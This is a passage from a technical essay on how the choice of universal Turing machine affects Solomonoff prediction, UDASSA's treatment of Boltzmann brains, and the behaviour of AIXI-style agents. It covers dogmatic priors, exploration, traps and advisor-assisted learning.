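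The proposal that Dai's title refers to as UD+ASSA, which people now usually write as UDASSA, solves this by dividing each world's weight among its moments. The letters stand for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". Dai had put the idea forward on his mailing list in the late 1990s, before he turned against it. It treats a moment of someone's experience as the output of a program with two parts, one that generates the world and another, the pointer, that locates the moment within it. The weight of moment m is then roughly

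$$w(m) \approx 2^{-(\ell(\text{world}) + \ell(\text{pointer}))}$$

If the world's program has 500 bits and the pointer has 200, the weight is 2^(−700). Pointers are self-delimiting, so the pointer factors in any one world add up to at most 1. The combined weight of the world's inhabitants therefore cannot exceed the world's own weight, however many there are. In a world with 4^n inhabitants, most pointers need at least about 2n bits, and the total is no longer infinite.

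However, the shares are far from equal. A moment beside a conspicuous landmark has a short pointer, so a civilisation could increase its own weight by building the largest obelisk in the universe. The length of a pointer also depends on the machine's language. One machine may have short instructions for coordinates in space and time, and another for finding patterns. A pointer that gives coordinates favours different people from one that picks out the first brain in a given state.

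UDASSA also relies on the unproven assumption that the shortest program for an experience splits into a world and a pointer. The two parts could share bits. For instance, a program might reuse the code for the laws of physics as the coordinates of a place, which would give moments there extra weight for no reason an inhabitant could discover. Other short programs might produce the experience without generating a recognisable world. It is therefore hard to say which moments UDASSA favours, even on a fully specified machine.

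### Boltzmann brains

UDASSA's most impressive success concerns observers formed by chance. Our universe may end up as atoms drifting about at random. Very rarely, some of them would form a working brain with false memories of an ordinary life, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. If this goes on for ever, infinitely many such brains will have exactly the experiences of any given person. Counting observers then suggests that the person is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

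Under UDASSA, the weight of a brain formed by random fluctuation depends on how hard it is to locate. A human brain has roughly 10^26 atoms, and the expected wait for a matching fluctuation grows exponentially with that number. Writing down the date of one fluctuation would therefore take something like 10^26 bits, which leaves such brains with practically no weight.

In a 2026 online exchange, one participant made this argument and another replied with a much shorter pointer to the Boltzmann brain. It first points to the ordinary observer, then adds an instruction to search the drifting atoms for the first brain in the same state. The extra instruction might take only 20 bits, which would give the Boltzmann brain about a millionth of the ordinary observer's weight. The first participant accepted the correction but thought the paradox was still largely solved, because people can do very little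 for their Boltzmann copies. Under the updateless rule, things that no policy can change likewise have no effect on which policy is chosen.

But a further comment pointed out that another machine can reverse a difference of 20 bits. Suppose a machine performs the search by default and needs a 20-bit prefix to switch it off. The ordinary observer's pointer is now 20 bits longer than the Boltzmann brain's, and the odds change from a million to one in favour of the ordinary observer to a million to one against. Another participant had objected that the Boltzmann brain's pointer must be longer because it contains the ordinary observer's. That is true on the original machine, but the containment is reversed on the altered one.

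No observation can restore the original order. Evidence normally overcomes a 20-bit advantage because the favoured hypothesis makes worse predictions. Here, the search is for a brain that has all of the observer's memories. When the observer sees something new, the search skips brains that lack the new memory and stops at a later one that has it. The instruction to search stays the same length, so the difference remains 20 bits.

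The participant who had first argued for UDASSA preferred a version in which short programs describe probability distributions over moments instead of individual moments. For example, one distribution might cover the first hundred billion years evenly, while another covers a period so long that it includes vast numbers of Boltzmann brains. Nearly all of those brains would experience noise, so an orderly experience is strong evidence for the shorter period. But an orderly experience is no evidence against a distribution that selects only brains matching the observer's, and such a distribution takes only a constant number of extra bits to describe.

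Penalizing running time makes far more difference. A program that searches for the matching brain has to run the world until the fluctuation occurs, which takes a number of steps exponential in the number of atoms. Dividing the Boltzmann brain's weight by that number lowers it by something like 10^26 bits again, and switching the search on by default recovers only 20 bits. The penalty also gives more weight to observers who live early. If computing a history takes time proportional to its length, someone who lived when the universe was half its present age gets one bit more than someone alive today, or two bits more on a machine that squares the running time.

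## What survives a change of machine when the task is prediction

Solomonoff designed the universal prior for prediction, the task in which the choice of reference machine matters least. A predictor reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, before seeing each symbol, gives a probability for each possible one. Two predictors with different universal machines may start with very different probabilities. But if they read the same sequence, their total scores can never differ by more than a fixed amount, and under fairly weak conditions their predictions converge.

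### A limit on the total loss

The simplest results measure a predictor's performance by its logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that actually comes next loses −log₂ p bits. It loses nothing if it was certain of the right symbol, 1 bit if it gave that symbol a probability of one half, and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1,024. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and their product is the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence in advance. The total loss on a string x of a predictor with prior M is therefore

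$$L_M(x) = -\log_2 M(x)$$

Now suppose that M is a mixture in which hypothesis ν has an initial weight of w_ν. Since M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w_ν ν(x), M(x) is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives

$$L_M(x) - L_\nu(x) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total log loss on x is at most 10 bits more than the hypothesis's, however long x is. Sterkenburg points out that this holds for every sequence, so it requires no assumption about where the data come from.

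ν can be the universal prior M_V of another machine V. Let q be the prefix that makes U imitate V. Coin tosses produce q with probability 2^(−ℓ(q)), and U then does what V would do, so M_U(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) M_V(x). The total loss of the predictor based on U therefore never exceeds that of the predictor based on V by more than ℓ(q) bits. The same argument works in the other direction. Let c be the length of the longer interpreter, which is an upper bound on the translation constant. The two total losses never differ by more than c bits, however long the sequence.

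Because the loss is logarithmic, even enormous differences in weight add little to it. World B had a 60-bit program on U and a one-bit program on V, so the change of machine changed its odds by a factor of 2^60. If the data are B's history, someone using V loses at most 1 bit in total, and someone using U loses at most 60. The friend who gave a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot was next door loses 1 bit when he opens the door and finds the room empty.

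The same reasoning limits the number of errors. Suppose the sequence follows a fixed rule and the predictor always names the symbol it considers more probable. Each time it is wrong, it has given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least 1 bit. Hutter notes in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that the number of errors therefore cannot exceed log₂(1/w). On B's history, the limit is 60 errors with U and one with V.

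No prediction method avoids these errors in general. Hutter considers a set of 2^n sequences in which every string of n bits begins exactly one sequence. For any deterministic predictor, one of these sequences has the opposite of the predicted bit at each of the first n steps, so the predictor makes n errors on it. A change of machine can reduce the errors on some sequences, but not on all of them.

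### Convergence on a random source

Many sequences have no fixed rule that determines every symbol. A source might produce 1 with probability 0.7 at some steps and 0.2 at others, according to some computable pattern. Hutter proves that if the source has weight w in the mixture, the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. For a binary source with weight 2^(−100), the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for the next symbol is off by more than 0.1 is therefore less than 3,500. Switching to a machine on which the source's weight is 2^(−120) raises that limit by about 700.

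These are limits on averages, but a much worse result is very unlikely. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) use a similar measure of distance in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* and show that the probability of its sum exceeding ln(1/w) by k or more is at most e^(−k/2). If k is 20, the probability is less than one in 20,000.

Predictions made with different machines also converge with each other. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if a probability measure gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the source, then its forecasts approach the source's with probability one. A mixture meets this condition for every source it includes. The universal prior on any machine includes every computable source, so when the source is computable, the predictions for the next symbol from all these priors approach the true values.

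This is the strongest argument for treating the choice of machine as a minor detail. It requires only that the two people give positive weight to the true source and see enough data. They can disagree about what is simple and start with very different weights.

### Bets that inherit the guarantee

These guarantees extend to some decisions. In Hutter's example, someone uses a forecast each morning to decide whether to take an umbrella or wear sunglasses, and the choice has no effect on the weather. Taking the umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while wearing sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. If the probability of rain is p, the expected losses are 0.1 + 0.2p for the umbrella and p for sunglasses, so the umbrella is better whenever p exceeds one eighth.

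For decisions of this kind, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hutter gives the bound

$$L_n^{\xi} - L_n^{\mu} \le 2D + 2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu} D}, \qquad D \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The first term on the left is the expected loss over n rounds of someone who acts on the mixture, and the second is the expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities. The difference between them can keep growing, unlike the difference in logarithmic loss, but only as fast as the square root of the informed person's loss. Suppose that w is 2^(−100) and the informed person loses 100,000 units in a million days. The person who acts on the mixture then loses at most about 5,400 more, or 0.005 a day. Lowering w to 2^(−120) adds about 530 to this limit over the million days.

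Hutter also calculates how long it takes to make money in a game with two dice. One die has two black faces and four white ones, and the other has four black and two white. The dealer chooses a die for each round by some fixed rule, such as using the first die whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Someone who knows the rule wins two thirds of the time and makes 33 cents a round on average. Someone who bets on the colour with the higher probability under the universal prior has a positive expected total profit after at most about 229 rounds per bit of the shortest program for the rule.

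A 20-bit rule therefore takes no more than about 4,600 rounds. If a different machine makes the program 10 bits longer, the limit rises by about 2,300 rounds. Switching from binary lambda calculus to combinatory logic can add at most 617 bits, which would raise the limit by about 141,000 rounds. The player may lose money before reaching the limit, but in the long run the average profit approaches 33 cents a round on every universal machine.

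This works because the player repeatedly faces the same kind of bet, sees the outcome whichever colour they choose, and cannot affect the dice. Hutter states the last condition and separately treats agents whose actions change what they observe.

### One prediction at a time

A limit on the total loss does not determine when the loss occurs. If two machines can differ by 20 bits, one of their predictors may lose all 20 on a single symbol that it gave a probability of about one in a million.

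For almost any prediction at any given moment, there is a universal machine that supports it. Suppose that a string x has a probability of 1/1,000 on U. The construction that gave world B a one-bit program can do the same for x followed by endless zeros. After seeing x, a predictor based on that machine gives a probability of more than 0.998 that the next symbol is 0. A second machine, with a one-bit program for x followed by endless ones, supports the opposite prediction just as strongly. Both predictors gave x the same high probability, so only the next symbol can distinguish them, and the one that predicted it wrongly loses about 10 bits or more.

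There is also no general way to work out when the disagreement will have faded. The bounds depend on the length of the shortest program for the source, which no algorithm can compute, and on c, which has no upper limit across all pairs of machines. The player in the dice game can absorb a few thousand bad rounds, but someone who makes one large bet has no later rounds in which to recover. Later rounds also can't make up for a bad result if the stakes vary so much that one early round outweighs all the others. Scaling the losses to lie between 0 and 1 then leaves most rounds with almost no weight, and the average loss may be small even if the one decision that mattered went wrong.

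### Sequences on which predictions never agree

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, as long as the source assigns the set of exceptions probability zero. Sterkenburg reports that for every pair of universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

This is compatible with the limit on total loss because differences in loss at separate steps can cancel. Suppose U gives the next symbol a probability of 2/3 and V gives it 1/2, and the two probabilities are swapped at the following step. If this pattern continues, the total losses never differ by more than about 0.4 bits, yet the predictions differ at every step. The average losses per symbol do converge to each other on every sequence, because they differ by at most c bits divided by the number of symbols.

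The exceptions include some Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every effective test of randomness. For a fair coin, such a sequence has the right frequency of heads and of every other pattern. Hutter and Muchnik constructed one such sequence, α, and a universal prior that gives its next symbol a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed share of the steps, although the correct probability at each step is one half.

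To build the prior, they read each infinite sequence as a binary fraction and added a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below α. When the next digit of α is 0, any number that matches α so far but continues with 1 is larger than α, so the added hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the next digit being 0. If the digit after that is 1, the added hypothesis still has enough probability left to dominate the mixture. Because α is random, 01 occurs in it infinitely often, so the prediction error never disappears. In their numerical example, the added hypothesis has 8/9 of the weight and an ordinary universal prior has the rest.

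Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal prior converges on every random sequence. They constructed a predictor that does so for every computable source, but it is not universal. The failure hardly matters to someone tossing a real coin, because the probability of getting α is zero. It matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee for the one sequence they are observing, without assuming that it came from a random source.

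### Neth's dilemma

So far, the predictors have used the universal prior itself, which no algorithm can compute. Its predictions are even harder to compute than its probabilities for whole strings. A program can approximate the probability of a string from below, with estimates that never decrease, but a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities. Sterkenburg shows that a program's estimates of this ratio converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be further from it than an earlier one.

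A common reply is that people can use a computable approximation to the universal prior, which remains the ideal. Sven Neth argues, as Sterkenburg reports, that this reply conflicts with the appeal to convergence. Any computable probability measure gives zero probability to some computable sequence, such as the one built to make its predictions fail at every step. Two approximations may give zero probability to different sequences, in which case they don't meet the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

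Two people with computable priors can see the same data and never converge in their predictions. For example, one might treat every symbol as the toss of a fair coin, while the other is certain that every symbol will be 0. However many zeros they see, the first person still gives the next symbol a one-half probability of being 0. The first person also gives a probability of zero to all the remaining symbols being 0, which the second considers certain.

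A defender of the universal prior therefore has to choose between the exact priors, which converge but which nobody can use, and usable approximations, which may disagree forever. With approximations, differences caused by the choice of reference machine may also be permanent.

One possible reply is to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Two computable mixtures over the same list of sources converge with probability one on data from any source on the list, and they obey the same limits on total loss. This guarantee may be all that a practical forecaster needs. But someone has to choose the list, and it must leave out some computable patterns, while the universal prior was attractive because it left out none.

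Another reply is that a person's real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and that the approximations are only tools for estimating and reporting them. Two people's real probabilities would then converge even if their reports did not. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since everything it does comes from some computable process. Even if it can, the guarantee of convergence would apply to probabilities the agent never acts on, because its bets would depend on the reports.

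Sterkenburg points out that, for any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine and choose a finite limit on computation so that the method counts as an approximation of that machine's universal prior. The advice to approximate "the" universal prior therefore rules out no computable method until someone specifies the machine.

### Learned approximations

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much an approximation loses. They consider a predictor, such as a neural network, that learns from sequences drawn from a universal mixture. Its error, η, is the average number of extra bits it loses on such sequences compared with the exact mixture.

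This error has little effect on average. If the test sequences come from sources drawn with the same weights as in training, the approximation adds at most 0.69η to the expected total of squared errors. On a single source of weight w, however, it can add an amount proportional to η/w. For example, the predictor can replace good predictions with coin flips after some rare opening string. This hardly changes its average error because the string seldom occurs, but it affects every sequence from a source that always begins with that string.

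Li and Teng then ask what happens if the training weights come from one universal machine and the test weights from another. In this case, no source's weight rises by more than a factor of 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in program length and the other from rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1. Compared with the exact mixture for the second machine, the extra squared error is at most of the order of

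$$c + 4^{c}\,\eta$$

The guarantee has the same form after a change of machine, and the limit does not depend on the length of the sequence. The first term is the small amount that changing machines would add to the limit even for an exact predictor. The second multiplies the approximation error by a factor that grows exponentially with c. If c is 10, Li and Teng's more detailed formula limits the extra error to about 21 when η is a millionth of a bit, but about 7,900 when η is a hundredth of a bit.

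World B shows that the large factor is not just a loose estimate. An exact predictor based on U makes at most 60 errors on B's history. Suppose an approximation has an η of 2^(−20), about a millionth of a bit. Once B's history is long enough, U gives the opening of that history a probability of about 2^(−60), so replacing a later prediction with a coin flip adds at most about 2^(−60) bits to the average error. The approximation can therefore guess at random for 2^40 symbols, roughly a trillion, without exceeding its error limit. On V, where B has at least half of the weight, those guesses account for most of the average error.

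Li and Teng suggest training on more sequences from important but rare sources. If such sources make up a share λ of the training data, the extra error on them is at most on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however little weight they had originally. This removes the dependence on the original machine for those sources, but someone has to decide in advance which sources are important and what share they should have.

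## Why the guarantee does not carry over to choosing actions

Changing the machine increases a predictor's loss only slightly because the loss depends on the logarithm of a weight, so a factor of 2^c adds at most c bits. An agent that chooses actions multiplies the weights themselves by utilities and adds the results. Its actions also determine what it observes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct bad weights.

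### How a bounded factor reverses a decision

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), specialists have treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant, since the theorems they prove hold on every universal machine. But for an agent comparing worlds, the invariance theorem guarantees only that the weights of any world ν on two machines satisfy

$$2^{-c}\, w_U(\nu) \;\le\; w_V(\nu) \;\le\; 2^{c}\, w_U(\nu)$$

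Suppose an action brings gains in some worlds and losses in others. On U, the weighted gains add up to G and the weighted losses to H, so the action is worth G − H. On V, the weight of every gain may be divided by 2^c and the weight of every loss multiplied by 2^c, making the action worth 2^(−c)G − 2^c H. Its value is certain to stay positive only if G > 2^(2c) H.

The theorem limits how much each term can change between machines, but the total can still change sign. With c = 1, an action with gains of 3 and losses of 1 is worth 2 on U but may be worth −0.5 on V. With c = 10, the gains must be about a million times the losses to guarantee that changing the machine won't reverse the decision, and few real choices are that one-sided.

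### A guarantee for agents that cannot lose

Something does survive if no utility is negative, as a short calculation shows. Let W_U(π) be the value of policy π by U's weights, and let π_U and π_V be the best policies by the weights of U and V. Then

$$W_U(\pi_V) \ge 2^{-c}\, W_V(\pi_V) \ge 2^{-c}\, W_V(\pi_U) \ge 2^{-2c}\, W_U(\pi_U)$$

The first and last steps hold because changing the machine alters every term by a factor of at most 2^c and all the terms have the same sign. The middle step holds because π_V is the best policy under V's weights. An agent that uses V's weights therefore achieves at least 2^(−2c) times the best possible value, with both values calculated using U's weights.

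With c = 1, the agent is guaranteed a quarter of the best value. With c = 100, it is guaranteed only 2^(−200) of it, or about 6 × 10^(−61). If the best policy according to U saves eight billion lives on average, the other agent is guaranteed to save only about 5 × 10^(−51) lives on average. A constant of 100 bits is not large, since the known interpreters between binary lambda calculus and combinatory logic are longer than that.

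The guarantee also depends on where the zero of utility lies, which is arbitrary in expected-utility theory because adding the same number to the utility of every outcome doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose the weights total 1, c is 1, and policies range in value from 0 to 1. The guarantee is then 0.25. If 1 is added to every utility, the values range from 1 to 2 and the guarantee is 0.5, which even the worst policy exceeds. If 1 is subtracted instead, some utilities become negative and the calculation no longer applies.

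### AIXI

Most of what is known about machine dependence in action concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI has a universal prior over environments and follows the policy with the highest expected reward:

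$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here V is the expected total discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The formula has the same form as the updateless rule. AIXI discards environments inconsistent with its observations, but this makes a difference only when a policy affects worlds the agent has ruled out.

The calculation above applies to AIXI because no reward is negative. Zero has a definite meaning here, since some environments in the mixture stop producing output and the standard formula counts every reward after that point as 0. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction each time. If each reward counts half as much as the one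 before, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky action. The choice of zero is therefore a judgement about how bad it is for the interaction to end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability in a universal prior corresponds to a real chance of death, so this zero is also a stipulation.

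AIXI inherits part of the guarantee for prediction, since its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy. But it has no such guarantee for its estimates of actions it doesn't take, and choosing an action requires comparing the two kinds of estimate. The choice of machine can therefore greatly affect how AIXI behaves. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed universal priors that make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly, and concluded that no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible.

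### The indifference prior

Suppose that the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps. Leike and Hutter build a machine U′ that reads the first m bits of its program as a key, s. At step k, it reverses the agent's action if the kth bit of the key is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. U′ then runs U on the rest of the program with the altered actions:

$$U'(s\,p,\; a) = U(p,\; a \oplus s)$$

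The program comes from coin tosses, so each bit of the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Whatever the agent does at step k, the action that reaches the environment is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rewards have the same probabilities under every policy, so all policies tie for the agent's whole lifetime, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

The agent can't use experience to break the tie, because even if it could infer that U′ had reversed its first ten actions, the eleventh bit of the key would still be an independent coin toss.

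U′ is universal because a key of m zeros leaves every action unchanged, so it can do anything U can with a program m bits longer. For a lifetime of a million steps, that is a million extra bits. The construction works only for a lifetime of m steps, so the tie can end if the agent starts to care about step m + 1. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has a similar weakness. If a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the error bound allows a mistake on every one of the first m symbols.

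### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction needs no limit on the agent's lifetime. Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and any ordinary universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 and continues to do so for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. For any small positive number ε, the new prior is

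$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

Now let h be any history in which the agent has followed π. Since ν and ξ give h the same probability, observing it doesn't favour either of them. The posterior weight of ν is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

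If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobeying will send it to hell. It is just as sure after a billion steps of obeying, because only disobeying could show that the threat is empty.

The agent compares the two options as follows. If it keeps to π, both parts of the mixture give the same expected reward, V_ξ^π(h). If it takes any other action, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so the expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore does what π prescribes whenever

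$$V_{\xi}^{\pi}(h) > \varepsilon$$

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the ordinary mixture predicts a reward of 0.02 for doing nothing and 1 for opening the door. The agent does nothing, because it expects a reward of less than 0.01 from opening the door. It will stop doing nothing only if the reward it expects from doing nothing falls below 0.01.

The same prior predicts almost as well as ξ on any history h that π produces. It gives h (1 + ε)/2 times the probability that ξ does, so its total logarithmic loss on h is less than 1 bit higher. Two agents could therefore predict what they see almost equally well even if one of them stays still forever.

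Leike and Hutter can make AIXI's expected reward match that of any computable policy as closely as they like, in every environment. For example, a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly earns an average reward of 1/3, so AIXI can be made to do worse than random guessing. On a row of slot machines, it can be made to stay forever with any machine that pays something. These results also apply to other Bayesian agents that learn by acting, as long as nothing restricts how they weight their hypotheses.

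### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same weighted sum as a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same machine as AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and maintains that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. Those principles may support universal priors as a class, but they don't determine which machine to use, and the score depends on the tester's choice of machine.

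Leike and Hutter show this in two ways. The first is to give AIXI a suitable dogmatic prior, which brings its score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test based on an ordinary machine. The second is to leave AIXI unchanged and use a test that gives weight 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. On this test, AIXI scores at most ε, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior gives that policy a score within ε of the maximum.

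A criterion that uses no weights, such as Pareto optimality, would avoid the problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal on every universal machine, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

Suppose a rival policy does better than π in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes π's action and 0 if it doesn't. The rival does worse there, so it can't dominate π. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action. Comparing policies across all environments therefore excludes none of them unless the environments are weighted,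 and which policies are excluded then depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Are the machines too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter themselves say people should regard both machines as unnatural. This is a good reply to the indifference prior, whose machine has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime. One could require an acceptable machine to have short interpreters to and from some standard machine, which would exclude U′ for any long lifetime.

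The same test may not exclude a dogmatic machine. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, an interpreter for the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 7 bits when ε is 0.01. An interpreter for the dogmatic machine on the standard one has to include descriptions of the standard machine, the policy π and the number ε, plus a constant amount of code. For a policy as simple as doing nothing, this could plausibly take a few hundred bits in a compact language. The test also presupposes a standard machine, which would still have to be chosen. Young infers that if some class of universal machines is especially suitable for induction, its members must not be able to assign arbitrary weights.

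AIXI can go wrong even on a machine that everyone accepts. *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* proves that AIXI is in a certain sense sometimes suboptimal, and extends the result to any prior that stays fixed. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example without any threat of hell. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability one half to its giving 0 forever. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

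At the first step, the agent assigns probability 1/4 to the uncertain action already paying. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, which is more than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent should try it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to pay at step 101, the agent earns half of what it could have from then on.

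A small change in the weights is enough to reverse this decision. Another try is worthwhile if the probability that the action gives an immediate reward is above 1/11. Raising that probability from 1/103 to more than 1/11 requires multiplying the odds by about ten, and a four-bit change in relative program length multiplies them by 16. Even with ordinary weights, then, the prior determines when the agent stops exploring, and the dogmatic prior is an extreme case of this.

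### Adding exploration

If AIXI's problem is that it explores too little, the obvious remedy is to make it explore more. Several agents that explore more are asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine is used, meaning their expected reward approaches the best available in any computable environment. In the weak version of this property, the gap closes only on average over time.

One such agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. With a dogmatic prior and an ε of 0.01, it draws the hell environment about 99 per cent of the time and obeys. Eventually it draws another environment where disobeying is best, finds that nothing terrible happens, and gives hell a weight of zero from then on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues,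 2025) names Thompson sampling as a remedy for dogmatic priors.

Another agent, Inq, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq has the strong version of the property if its planning horizon is bounded. Leike and Hutter had listed the strong version as impossible, but the theorem they cited covers only deterministic policies, and Inq sometimes acts at random.

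*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) achieves almost as much with a far simpler method. Its agent predicts its own future rewards instead of modelling the environment, and takes a random action at a small constant rate. A rate of one random action in 10,000 steps is enough to get within 0.1 of the best value when each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true pattern of its own rewards, but that hypothesis may have any positive weight.

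These theorems restore some of the independence that prediction has, but only in the long run, and their definition of success ignores disasters. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as it can from its current situation. If it has fallen into a trap it cannot escape, every policy earns the same reward there, so the agent counts as optimal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) also considers regret, the total reward the agent has missed compared with the best policy from the start. The average regret per step goes to zero if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, but may not otherwise.

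Cohen and colleagues prove that agents of this kind cannot avoid the danger, assuming that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal rewards for ever. However many times an agent has tried a course of action, some computable environment matches everything so far and would give the maximum reward for ever after one more try. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to keep trying. If each try carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction, the probability of surviving 10,000 tries is about 0.00005. In the long run, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which for a capable agent means losing much of its ability to act.

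Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when further exploration is not worth the risk. As an example, one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but didn't test it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. However, AIXI estimates the risk of exploring from its prior, so this defence again depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

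### Traps and second chances

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 every time, while action b leads to a state where the reward is always 0, whatever the agent does. In the other, a and b are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both, because the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in when it first acts, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

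With a universal prior, the agent chooses the action that is safe in the environment with the greater weight. If one environment's program is one bit shorter than the other's on U but one bit longer on V, agents using U and V take opposite actions, and one of them loses everything. Exploration cannot help, because both actions are irreversible.

Kosoy notes that most regret guarantees avoid this case by assumption. Some researchers assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to its starting point after each one or ignore the losses that an earlier trap causes in later episodes. Algorithms with guarantees across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Such guarantees suit a game that the agent can restart, but not surgery, controlling a spacecraft or making a decision about a whole world.

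An agent that reasons as AIXI does can overcome a bad prior if it can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter mention one class of environments in which the policy that is optimal under any given prior approaches the true optimum. In these environments, the current state contains all the relevant information and every state remains reachable from every other. The agent must also look further and further ahead as time goes on. Exploring is then worthwhile, because mistakes do only temporary harm and the agent keeps benefiting from what it learns.

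### A learning phase

A designer could also train the agent before letting it act on its own, with an operator overriding its controls to make it try many actions regardless of its prior. This works against a simple dogmatic prior. If the operator makes the agent disobey π once and the agent then receives any reward, that observation contradicts the hell environment, whose weight falls to zero.

But training only reduces the weight of environments that badly predict what happens during it. Suppose one environment matches the real world throughout the training phase but rewards the agent enormously if it later destroys the sun. No operator will test that, so training leaves the odds between this environment and the real one unchanged. The same is true of an environment in which punishments for disobedience begin the day after training ends. A longer training phase removes more of these environments,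 but for any finite phase there are others that differ from the real world only afterwards. Whether they influence the agent's choices depends on the weights it started with.

Kosoy's agent can let an advisor choose the action on any round throughout its life, and it then sees what the advisor did. In the example with actions a and b, one such round is enough, because an advisor who knows the environment takes the safe action. In the general algorithm, the agent chooses an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might have taken the same action. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose.

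The guarantee requires the advisor never to enter a trap and to take the best long-term action with at least a fixed probability. The upper bound on the agent's average regret then shrinks with the fourth root of its planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer makes the bound ten times smaller. The theorem also assumes a finite list of N hypotheses, each with finitely many states, and the bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5. A universal prior includes infinitely many hypotheses, so the theorem gives no bound for it. Applying the theorem therefore requires someone to choose which hypotheses to list, much as defining a universal prior requires someone to choose a universal Turing machine.

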